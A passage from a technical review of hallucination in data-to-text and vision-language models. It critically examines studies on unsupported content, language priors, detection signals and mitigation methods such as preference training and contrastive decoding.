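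They then trained a language model on 103 hand-edited reports to mark words that refer to earlier scans, and deleted the marked words from the whole collection. This reduced the number of keywords by 68%. Deletion sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." It also cannot supply the missing information when a report says only that the heart is "stable", so a person has to look at the image and describe the heart's condition.

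After training on the edited reports, a report-writing system scored slightly better against a test set from which medical experts had removed references to earlier scans. Its best result on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rose from 0.229 to 0.235. Ramesh and colleagues show examples with fewer such references, but they do not count them across the system's output. The system selects existing reports or sentences instead of writing new ones, so cleaning the collection directly removes phrases it could reuse.

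A later experiment with a model that writes its own text had a less encouraging result. For *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to edit about 20,000 reports. They searched for keywords to estimate how often reports referred to earlier scans.

| Model | Lines per report that mention earlier scans | Reports with at least one |
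|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original reports | 1.34 | 51.6% |
| Then trained further on the edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% |
| Trained to prefer edited reports to the originals | 0.28–0.42 | 20.9–27.4% |

Incomplete cleaning may explain the results that led Banerjee and colleagues to conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, leaving 23,169 lines with a keyword in 19,806 edited reports, or 1.17 per report. The model trained on these reports produced 1.28 such lines per report, roughly as expected if it learned to reproduce the unsupported content in its training texts. Preference training worked better because it used the difference between the two versions of each report and directly lowered the probability of the unwanted lines. The experiment shows that partial cleaning can fail, but it did not test a fully clean collection.

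Cleaning also has a possible drawback. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a model trained without comparisons loses the ability to describe real changes when a hospital does supply earlier scans. That is a good reason to consider adding the earlier scans to the training data instead, so that the comparisons have support and the model can learn when to make them. For patients with no earlier scan, the reports should contain no comparison.

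### Captions written by other models

Van Miltenburg found that people who write captions guess at relationships and occupations. Developers now also train on captions written by vision-language models, and these captions contain their own errors. This practice became common in training image generators after DALL-E 3 showed the value of long, detailed captions.

Yu and colleagues measured these errors in captions for 400,000 web images. They used GPT-4o to list the objects mentioned in a sample of 1,000 captions from each source and to judge three times whether each object was in the picture.

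| Captions | Average length in words | Objects per caption | Share of objects not in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B-v1.6 | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% |
| Original web text | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% |

The original web captions had a similar error rate, so replacing them with model-written ones did not make each mention less reliable. But the model-written captions are longer and mention three times as many objects, so each includes roughly 1.1 to 1.3 objects that are not in the image, compared with 0.4 for the web captions. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o, which judged the captions, makes mistakes.

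Yu and colleagues report that differences in caption quality persistently affected the image generators they trained on these captions. Image generators turn text into images and captioning models do the reverse, so this is only indirect evidence for captioning. Still, as in the biography example, a captioning model that closely fits its training texts will reproduce many of their errors, here descriptions in which 17% of the objects are absent from the images. The human biographer knew the nationality that the source left out, whereas the first captioning model invented these objects. The new model can also add mistakes of its own.

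### A test across language models

Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, examined whether divergence also affects larger models. They trained models from the T5, OPT and Llama 2 families on E2E and two other datasets, then divided the test examples into five groups by divergence. Their measure is

divergence = 1 − (longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer text)

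where the longest common subsequence is the largest number of words that appear in the same order in the source and the reference. Consistency fell as divergence rose for all six models, though less on E2E than on the other datasets. The larger model in each family scored better than the smaller one. Mahapatra and Garain take this as a sign that size makes models less sensitive to divergence, but a larger model could score higher throughout and still decline just as steeply.

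The measure cannot distinguish unsupported content from differences in wording. For example, van Deemter's restaurant record is written as "x restaurant Italian low", and the reference is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant". Only two words match in order and the longer text has six, so the divergence is 0.67, even though the record supports the whole reference.

The consistency scores have a related problem, because they largely compare the output with the reference instead of the source. If a reference omits a fact or adds one, a faithful output will differ from it and may lose points. Part of the decline could therefore come from the scoring. People also compared a sample of outputs with the source and found errors in 12% to 37% of them, depending on the model and dataset. But Mahapatra and Garain do not break these results down by divergence.

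The study also measures divergence in the test examples, which the models did not learn from. Difficult examples may have both divergent references and inconsistent outputs without one causing the other. A direct test would be to train the same model on versions of a dataset with different amounts of unsupported content and judge all the outputs against the same sources.

### Models that work from a prompt

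Many current systems write from a prompt without any training on the dataset's reference texts. Such a model has not learned how often WikiBio biographies add a nationality, so the simple explanation, that it learned to add unsupported facts from those texts, cannot apply. Mahapatra and Garain trained all their models on the task and left prompting to future work.

Reference texts can still enter through the prompt. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) includes a RotoWire prompt with optional examples and the instruction "You must remain faithful to the provided statistics". If the examples are sportswriters' reports that end by mentioning the next game, they show the model the behaviour that the instruction forbids.

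A model can also learn to add unsupported statements from its general training text. Match reports on the web mention upcoming games, usually without a table that supports them. Parikh and colleagues provide limited evidence on this from two ToTTo models, one first trained on books alone and the other on books and Wikipedia, which contains the unedited versions of ToTTo's sentences. On tables unlike those in the ToTTo training data, 74.2% of the books-only model's outputs were faithful, compared with 66.6% for the model also trained on Wikipedia. On more familiar tables, the model trained on both did slightly better, so the effect of the Wikipedia text is uncertain.

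The kinds of errors prompted models make suggest that divergence plays a limited role. Divergence mainly predicts extrinsic hallucinations, which cannot be checked against the source, but in the study by Onderková and colleagues, every prompted model produced far more incorrect or misleading passages than uncheckable ones. Human writers do not routinely misreport the figures in front of them, so imitating their texts does not explain most of these errors well.

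Developers can check whether the examples in a prompt cause unsupported additions by running the same model on the same records with the original examples, with edited examples and with no examples. If there are fewer additions with the edited examples, the original ones were partly responsible. Any additions that remain without examples must have another cause, such as a language prior from the model's general training.

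## Testing whether the model is guessing from language patterns

A captioning model can mention a bench that isn't in the photograph for two reasons. It may have misread the picture, for example by mistaking a low wall for a bench. Or it may have made little use of the picture and written "bench" because the word often follows "sitting on a", an effect of its language prior. The caption looks the same either way, so researchers need further tests to identify the cause. Most of these tests compare what the model writes with what a model would predict without the source.

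### Image consistency and language consistency

Rohrbach and colleagues, who introduced CHAIR, also trained two extra models to investigate the causes of the errors it counts. One received only the image and estimated the probability that each MSCOCO object was in it. The other was a language model trained on MSCOCO captions, which received only the preceding words and predicted the next one. For an object word w, the two scores are

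image consistency = P(w | image)

language consistency = 1 ÷ R(w)

where R(w) is the word's rank among the language model's predictions. The most likely word scores 1, the next most likely 1/2, and so on. The score for a caption is the average over the objects it mentions.

One model in the study wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's top predictions for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl, in that order. "Fork" therefore has the highest possible language consistency, and the earlier words in the caption probably led to the error.

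The scores do not completely separate the two causes. An image model trained on whole photographs can learn that forks tend to lie beside plates, and may then predict a fork that isn't visible. *VisER* (2026), a method for detecting invented objects, addresses the same problem in newer systems, where an invented object can seem well supported because it fits the scene or the preceding text.

### Removing parts of a captioning model

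Rohrbach and colleagues then simplified the TopDown model step by step until it matched a much more basic model called FC. The table shows how often each version described objects that were not in the image.

| Version | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| No attention (the model no longer focuses on particular image regions) | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Also no separate features for image regions | 25.7% | 17.8% |
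| Also one text-generating layer instead of two | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| Also image supplied only at the start (FC) | 23.6% | 15.8% |

Hallucination increased most when the model lost information about where things were in the picture. The last step slightly reduced hallucination, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that a model that receives the image at every word, but without spatial detail, may overfit to the visual features.

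The versions that hallucinated less tended to make errors that the image model would also make, while those that hallucinated more tended to make the language model's errors. On a harder test with new combinations of objects, image consistency fell, but language consistency was similar for all versions. Early in training, the FC model's errors resembled the language model's, and later they resembled the image model's, apparently because it learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the picture.

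This is a pattern across five closely related models, so it cannot show why any particular object appeared in a caption. But it is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated systems, because the models shared the same code and differed by one component at a time.

### How one invented object affects the next words

On average, invented objects appeared at the sixth word of captions about nine words long. Certain words often came before them, such as "sitting" and "top" before dining tables and "kitchen" before sinks. Objects that were in the picture had similar effects, as when a model added a laptop to a picture of a cat.

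Rohrbach and colleagues measured how an invented object affects the rest of a caption by building a version of TopDown that could not name MSCOCO objects absent from the image. Both versions wrote the same words until the ordinary one invented an object. The words after that differed in 47.3% of cases. Sometimes one invented object led to another, as when a false "cat" was followed by a false "chair", or a false "dog" by a false "frisbee".

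Some of the differences were not further errors. For one picture, the ordinary version wrongly called an animal a cat but then correctly mentioned a frisbee. The restricted version wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground" and left out the frisbee. The 47.3% is therefore how often an invented object changed the rest of the caption, and it caused additional hallucinations less often than that.

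### Uncertainty in captions and table descriptions

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied captioning and data-to-text generation together. They expected a model to be more likely to hallucinate when it was unsure of the next word. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

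A model can be unsure because several words would do equally well, or because its training did not settle which one is right. To separate these cases, Xiao and Wang trained several copies of each model and compared their predictions:

total uncertainty = entropy of the copies' average prediction

uncertainty in the data = average of the copies' separate entropies

disagreement among models = total uncertainty − uncertainty in the data

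Uncertainty that comes from the data is usually called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from disagreement among models is called epistemic. Xiao and Wang illustrate the difference with three models that choose among three tokens. In case A, every model gives each token a probability of 1/3. In case B, each model gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the other two.

| | Case A | Case B |
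|---|---|---|
| Average probability of each token | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Uncertainty in the data | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Disagreement among models | 0 | 0.99 |

The total is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, in both cases. In case A, all the models spread their probability across the tokens. In case B, each model puts almost all its probability on one token, but different models favor different tokens.

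For four captioning models trained on MSCOCO, objects were more likely to be hallucinated when entropy was higher. Object hallucination had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with disagreement and 0.13 to 0.30 with uncertainty in the data. Xiao and Wang call both correlations weak. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation, so disagreement is a poor basis for judging a single word. Verbs followed a similar pattern. In the FC model's captions, none of the verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less were wrong for the picture, compared with 31% of those above 4.0.

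Xiao and Wang trained a data-to-text model on ToTTo and calculated the average entropy of each sentence it wrote. They then had people judge the 5% of sentences with the highest averages, the 5% in the middle and the 5% with the lowest.

| Average uncertainty | Faithful | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| High | 41% | 46% |
| Medium | 79% | 87% |
| Low | 99% | 100% |

The difference is large, but these groups come from the extremes and the exact middle of the range. More than half of the high-uncertainty sentences were not fluent, so entropy partly identified sentences that were badly generated overall. An average can also hide a single invented name in an otherwise predictable sentence.

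Entropy does not directly measure whether a model used its source. A model that has learned to write "fork" after "broccoli and a" may give that word a high probability without using the image. Disagreement between copies of a model can also fail to reveal unsupported text when the training texts go beyond their sources. In the earlier example of writers' biographies, 30% of the reference texts stated a nationality that the table lacked. Well-fitted copies would all learn the same probabilities, so they would hardly disagree, even though the table supports none of the nationalities.

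### The same question for vision-language models

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models learned to write from a single dataset. A vision-language model such as LLaVA-1.5 connects an image encoder to a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so its language prior could be much stronger.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, ran a modern version of the consistency tests. They took the questions from POPE's random version that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and checked whether its image encoder could answer them without the language model. The encoder answered 83% of them correctly. Ren and colleagues concluded that object hallucinations come mainly from the language model.

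Their other figures weaken this conclusion. The encoder's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. If "present" is the positive answer, as in POPE, these figures imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects in the picture that LLaVA-1.5 had missed. They also imply that the encoder was right only about 15% of the time about absent objects, which are the hallucinations. A rule that always answered "present" would have scored almost as well overall.

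Ren and colleagues also compared the model's word probabilities with and without the image, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image changed the predictions less when the model was wrong. In one example, a picture showed Snow White with six dwarfs, but the model's answer was seven with or without the picture. A small divergence could mean that the model ignored clear evidence or that the encoder extracted little useful evidence from the picture.

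The close-ups in Wang and colleagues' DO-Bench avoid some of this ambiguity. If a model misses an object in the whole scene but recognizes it in a close-up, it probably had trouble seeing the object.

### Why average attention can mislead

Some researchers have looked for the cause inside the model. As a vision-language model writes each word, its attention mechanism assigns weights to parts of the image and to earlier words. If invented objects come from the language prior, one might expect the model to give the image less weight when it names them, and earlier studies reported this pattern.

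Zohrabi and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 5,000 MSCOCO images and found that the pattern depends on how researchers calculate the average. Overall, real objects received more image attention than invented ones, but at most positions in the text, invented objects received as much or more.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Attention to the image declines as a description gets longer, and invented objects tend to appear late in the description. The table illustrates the reversal with made-up numbers.

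| | Attention early in the text | Attention late in the text | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects (80% early, 20% late) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Invented objects (20% early, 80% late) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Invented objects receive more attention at both points, yet their overall average is lower because most of them come late.

Repetition also distorts the comparison, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared. In the model's last ten layers, attention to the image was sometimes higher for invented objects than for real ones. A lack of attention to the image is therefore not enough to explain invented objects.

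Attention weights are still useful when each layer and each attention head (one of the parallel units within a layer) is considered separately. Zohrabi and colleagues' detector, HaloProbe, combines these separate weights with word position and repetition. It correctly classified 90% of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions, but a detector that labeled every mention real would be right more than 84% of the time, because most mentions are real.

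### Whether the signals hold in other settings

In October 2026, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested seven ways of detecting invented objects from signals a model produces while generating text. One of their measures, AUROC, is how often an invented object is rated more likely to be invented than a real one, when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages for six vision-language models.

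| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-word prediction | 71.9% |
| Position of the word in the description | 79.7% |
| Position divided by the length of the description | 80.5% |
| Attention to earlier words of the description | 81.2% |
| Attention to the image | 81.3% |

Entropy still gives some information about hallucination in newer models, as it did in Xiao and Wang's study, but it does worse than a rule based only on a word's position in the text. The best internal signals are barely better than this rule, which uses neither the picture nor the meaning of the words.

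To test whether the detectors depended on an object's position in the text, Chen, Yang and colleagues deleted all the sentences before objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later. In a separate test, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." Both changes remove the earlier content, but only deletion moves the object much closer to the start. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 93% of the fall in hallucination score after deletion for the detector based on attention to the image, and 98% for the one based on attention to earlier words.

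They then asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. Invented objects appeared earlier in the descriptions, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B, both attention-based detectors performed close to chance. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, whose internal signals generally depended less on position. A detector that works well on ordinary descriptions may fail when the task changes the order in which objects are mentioned. Results for LLaVA also may not apply to newer or larger models.

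### Blank and altered images

A more direct test is to change the source and see whether the output changes. Chen, Yang and colleagues gave each model its own description again, but with a plain grey image in place of the photograph. They classified a hallucination as language-based if the model still predicted the invented object at the same point in the description, and as image-sensitive if the prediction changed.

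Detectors that used internal signals were clearly better than those based on output probabilities at detecting language-based hallucinations, but not image-sensitive ones. The researchers also ran the detectors with the grey image. For the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, the attention-based detectors stayed nearly as accurate, so they had hardly been using the image. But for some newer models, including Qwen3-VL, the detector based on attention to the image lost accuracy.

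The grey-image test can only partly identify why a model invents an object. If the invented object still appears in the text when the image is grey, the earlier words are enough to produce it, but the original photograph helped determine those words. If the word disappears, the photograph may still not support it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats such a change as evidence that the model is sensitive to the image, but a model that mistakes a wall for a bench is also responding to the image.

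Editing a photograph gives a more natural test. *HII-DPO* (2026) removed an object from a scene where it would normally appear and asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the result. In the paper's examples, the model repeatedly named the missing object and other things that would suit the scene. These are selected cases, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) changes the model's internal state instead of the picture. For 108 MSCOCO photographs, the researchers chose an absent object and added the model's internal representation of it while the model was processing the image or writing its answer. Without this change, none of the one-sentence captions mentioned the object. When they added the representation at a low strength during writing, 5% of captions mentioned the object, and at twice that strength, 42% did. When they added a visual version of the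 representation to the part of the model that holds the image, 87% did.

The yes-or-no answers changed much less. The model wrongly confirmed the absent object in 7% of photographs before the change and 12–19% after it, and adding an unrelated concept had a similar effect. This supports the earlier finding that a model can do well on direct questions and still invent objects in captions. It also shows that a false signal in the image representation and one introduced during writing can each put the same object in the caption. Because the experiment created the errors artificially, it cannot show which cause is more common in ordinary use.

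### Missing images

The most extreme test is to provide no image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the nonexistent pictures without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind that evaluators often use, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

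Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, which they define as adding unsupported details to a valid source. Under the definition based on support, the descriptions are also hallucinations, because a question alone supports no claim about what a picture shows. The behaviour is a practical risk when an image fails to upload. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, its answers often included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

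They also measured how well models could answer benchmark questions without the pictures:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Across four models and six benchmarks, the average scores were between 70% and 80%. This does not mean that the models ignored 70–80% of the pictures, partly because the score does not correct for guessing. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (44%) without seeing the images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both figures lowers the ratio to 57%.

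Clues in the questions explain part of the remaining success. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, scored higher than radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of vision, but a vision-language model may still use an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which compares answers with and without the image, similarly treats a match as only indirect evidence, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image.

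Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested wrong images as well as blank ones. Across ten types of image, ten unmodified models treated an invalid image as if it were the right one in 45–88% of cases. Ahmed and colleagues propose two explanations based on how the models learn. One concerns how little a model loses by ignoring the image:

loss without the image − loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

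Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, and each H is the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the question makes the answer easy to predict, the difference is small, and training does little to make the model use the image.

The same reasoning applies to captions, with the earlier words in place of the question. Suppose the picture always settles what someone is sitting on, and that 90% of captions continue "sitting on a" with "bench". A model that ignores the picture then has an extra loss of 0.33 nats at that word. If captions were split evenly between two words, the extra loss would be 0.69 nats. Training therefore does the least to make a model use the picture where the language pattern is strongest.

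The other explanation is that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them. The experiments support this explanation more directly. Training that included blank and wrong images, with refusals as the correct answers, reduced the rate to 3–18%, but general refusal training did not. Changing only the loss, so that ignoring the image was no longer a good strategy, left the rate near its original level.

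### Changing a record instead of a picture

Filippova applied the same idea to data by comparing models with and without the table, although she used the comparison to find unsupported words in reference texts rather than to explain a system's errors. Controlled changes are also easy to make in records, because an evaluator can edit one field and leave the rest unchanged.

The survey of training-free methods notes that a test for text should distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that does not mention it. In van Deemter's restaurant example, an evaluator could test the first case by changing the food from Italian to Norwegian. If the system still writes "Italian", it is not following that field, and the error is an intrinsic hallucination. The evaluator could test the second case by deleting the field. If the system still names a cuisine, it is guessing, and the error is extrinsic.

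A system might pass one of these tests and fail the other, for example by copying every value it receives but filling in a likely value when one is missing. The restaurant's name could also suggest its cuisine, so the evaluator should repeat both tests with a neutral name. If the guesses stop, the name was prompting them; otherwise, the system is probably relying on what restaurant descriptions usually contain.

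## Reducing unsupported content and counting the cost

A system can make fewer unsupported claims by getting more of its claims right or by making fewer claims overall. Most remedies do some of both, and an error rate alone cannot show how much of the improvement comes from each. Developers can restrict what the system can write, change its training, change how it selects words, or correct the finished text.

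### A better score from a shorter caption

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows ten objects from MSCOCO's 80 categories. One caption mentions eight objects, seven of which are in the picture. Another mentions four, all of them in the picture.

| | Detailed caption | Short caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects mentioned | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Invented objects | 1 | 0 |
| CHAIRᵢ | 12.5% | 0% |
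| Precision | 87.5% | 100% |
| Coverage | 70% | 40% |
| F1 | 78% | 57% |

The short caption has a perfect CHAIR score, but replacing the detailed caption with it removes three real objects along with the one invented object. Precision also rises, so it has to be reported with coverage. F1 combines the two, but it can hide a loss of coverage when a rise in precision offsets it.

### Restricting what the system can write

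Templates are the oldest restriction. The template system for basketball reports had a precision of over 99%, though its prose was stiff. Filippova points out that a handful of templates is enough to produce fluent and faithful biographies. Covering more kinds of facts is difficult because each needs its own wording, which has to fit whatever else is in the record.

Language models can take over some of this work. A developer can have a model write a program that describes each record, then test the program on sample records and correct it. The program runs without the model, so it cannot add a vegetarian menu unless a rule provides for one. But a mistaken rule affects every text produced with it, as happened with the Mavericks and the Bulls in the basketball template.

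A looser restriction is a copy mechanism, which lets a neural network take words directly from the source. At each step, the probability of a word w is

P(w) = g × P(w from the vocabulary) + (1 − g) × P(w copied from the source)

where g is the network's own estimate of how likely it is that the next word should come from the vocabulary. Copying helps with rare names and exact figures, but the first term can still produce unsupported words. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, trained such a network on WikiBio. An automatic labelling method marked 4.2% of the words in its output as unsupported, compared with 23.8% in the reference texts. A copied value can also end up in the wrong place, like the team records that one of the early basketball systems gave to the wrong team.

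### Changing the training

The methods for generating text from data in this part date from 2020 to 2022 and used models far smaller than current ones. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but developers who train on existing texts still have to deal with reference texts that include content their sources don't support.

Filippova kept all the training texts and tagged each input with one of five levels, based on how much unsupported content the reference text seemed to contain. In use, the system always receives the lowest level. In the earlier example of writers' biographies, 30% of the references stated a nationality missing from the table. If the tags were perfectly accurate, no reference with the lowest tag would state such a nationality, and a well-fitted model would learn to give it zero probability after that tag. The model would still learn grammar and vocabulary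 from all the texts.

People rated the results for 200 WikiBio tables. Filippova tested the tags with both of her noise measures. One measures word overlap with the table, and the other compares a model that is given the table with one that is not.

| Training | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tag from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
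| Tag from comparing two models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The word-overlap tag produced more strictly faithful sentences but slightly reduced coverage, while the other tag did not reduce coverage. BLEU fell from 41.0 to about 36 with either tag. This is weak evidence that the text got worse, because the reference texts contain many of the unsupported details that the method is meant to remove. The raters accepted claims that followed from background knowledge, so raters who relied on the source alone would have found fewer faithful sentences.

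One tag per example is a crude signal when only part of a reference lacks support. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore labelled individual words. Their method scores each word by whether it appears in the table or often occurs with the table's fields elsewhere in the dataset, then averages the scores within each statement. Their network generates text with three parallel parts. The first learns from supported words, the second from unsupported words, and the third from all words, to keep the sentences fluent. In "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table does not support "Italian", so the first part is switched off for that word during training. When the network is used, the developer decides how much weight each part gets.

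The method reduced the share of words labelled unsupported from 4.2% to 1.4%. This comparison favours the method because the same labelling procedure guided the training and measured the result, and that procedure finds only about 60% of the words that people mark as unsupported. The human ratings are better evidence. They also cover a simpler alternative, in which the researchers deleted the unsupported words from the training texts.

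| Texts | Fluent or mostly fluent | Factual | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 98.7% | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Network trained on texts with words deleted | 93.5% | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Network with three parts | 99.6% | 76.6% | 4.46 |

Deletion produced the most factual biographies, but they were shorter and less complete. For one man, the table gave a date of birth and three occupations, but the network wrote only that he "is a professor". The three-part network was less reliable but expressed about as much of the table as the human writers did.

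Both methods deal with unsupported additions in the references. In *R2D2*, Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) addressed a different error, in which a system picks the wrong name from the table. They trained a language model to write sentences and to detect false ones at the same time. They made the false sentences by replacing a name in a correct sentence with another from the same column. For example, in a sentence about the Assyrian king listed as Puzur-Ashur II's predecessor, they would replace the king's name with Erishum I. Training then raised the probability of the right name and lowered that of the wrong one.

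Three people judged 200 outputs for each of three datasets. These included FeTaQA, which contains questions about tables, and LogicNLG, which requires statements that involve inference. An output had adequate coverage if it contained at least as many facts as the reference.

| Dataset | Faithful: ordinary training | Faithful: joint training | Adequate coverage: ordinary | Adequate coverage: joint |
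|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA | 61.3% | 68.7% | 54.8% | 61.8% |
| LogicNLG | 40.7% | 41.2% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| ToTTo | 81.0% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 84.7% |

The improvement is large only on FeTaQA. About 17% of the ToTTo sentences were still unfaithful, and Nan and colleagues suspect that most of these errors involve relations between names, which a model does not learn from replaced names. Many LogicNLG sentences compare entries in a column, so a sentence can remain true after a name is replaced. The method seems to help mainly with errors that resemble the ones it creates artificially.

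Preference training is a more common choice for vision-language models. The developer supplies pairs of texts about the same image, and training raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. Banerjee and colleagues reduced mentions of earlier scans in radiology reports this way. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *From Suppression to Repair* that such methods often need additional supervision as well as further training. If people make the better text by deleting false claims from the worse one, it will always be shorter, and the model may simply learn to write less. Pairing texts of similar length would reduce this risk.

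### Penalizing uncertain words

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how it selects words. Since uncertain words are more likely to be wrong, Xiao and Wang modified beam search to avoid them. Instead of the partial texts with the highest log probability, their version keeps those with the highest value of

log P(y | x) − λ × u(y | x)

where u is the accumulated uncertainty of the text so far and λ sets the size of the penalty. They tried penalizing disagreement among five copies of the model, uncertainty in the data, or the total. The table shows results for one of their captioning models. The weights for the two kinds of uncertainty are on different scales.

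| Penalty | λ | Objects mentioned | Invented | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Disagreement | 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Disagreement | 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Uncertainty in the data | 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

The strongest penalty on disagreement cut the number of invented objects from about 400 to 230, but it also cut the number of real ones from about 6,930 to 6,260, a loss of about four real mentions for each invented one removed. This loss may matter less than it seems, because the captions still mentioned more of the listed objects than the human references did (6,114).

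Penalizing uncertainty in the data produced a similar error rate but much worse captions. More than a quarter of them became generic sentences such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for", which count as error-free under CHAIR.

The results for ToTTo were worse. A moderate penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but with 100 sentences per setting, this difference could easily be chance. Fluency fell from 92% to 83%. With a stronger penalty, fluency fell to 73%, faithfulness dropped back to 80%, and the share of sentences with less information than the reference rose from 34% to 52%. In one case, the ordinary system wrote that Barrows III received 164 points in "virgin islands at the 2008 summer olympics". The system with the strong penalty reported the score but left out the Olympics.

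Critic-driven decoding, another method from before 2025, uses a separate classifier instead of the model's own uncertainty. For each possible next word, the classifier estimates whether the source supports the text so far with that word added. The decoder combines this estimate with the probability the language model gives the word, so it can reject an unsupported word even when that probability is high. How well the method works depends on how accurate the classifier is on unfinished sentences.

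### Comparing a clear image with a distorted one

Contrastive decoding is aimed at the language prior. The model predicts the next word twice, once from the real image and once from a version that should encourage hallucination, such as a blurred image. Each word has a raw score, called a logit, from which the model calculates its probability. As Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, the new score is

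new score = (1 + α) × score with the clear image − α × score with the distorted image

where α sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose a woman is sitting on a low wall, but the model slightly prefers the word "bench". With α = 1, the scores could change as follows.

| Word | Clear image | Distorted image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wall" | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| "bench" | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

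The correction works here because distorting the image lowers the score of "wall" more than the score of "bench". If it lowered the score of "bench" more, the same formula would strengthen the error. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this condition by comparing the scores of real and invented objects at the same point in a text. They found that some contrastive methods consistently favour the real object, while others make strong corrections that also introduce more errors.

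Much of the published benefit appears to come from a filter that these methods usually apply alongside the contrast. The filter discards every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable word's, which moves random sampling closer to greedy decoding, where the most probable word is always chosen. Bendre and colleagues tested three widely used methods and found that greedy decoding alone accounted for most of their improvement in captioning. When they replaced the contrastive correction with random noise of similar size and kept the filter, benchmark scores stayed the same or improved. Chen, Li and colleagues also found that the filter lowered CHAIR for all four methods they examined, without changes to the contrast.

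Yes-or-no tests can also make a method look better than it is. With the method SID, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.7% because the model answered "yes" more often, which also raised the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed from 8.1% to 8.9%. Another method, AvisC, was slightly less accurate, at 84.5%, but reduced false confirmations to 7.0%, so it would be the better choice for avoiding invented objects.

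Zhao and colleagues found that VCD, which adds noise to the image, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object only from 51.4% to 48.4%. For InstructBLIP, the share rose from 46.2% to 56.6%. The unmodified models used greedy decoding, a stricter baseline than random sampling. Greedy decoding is worth trying before contrastive decoding because it needs only one prediction per word instead of two.

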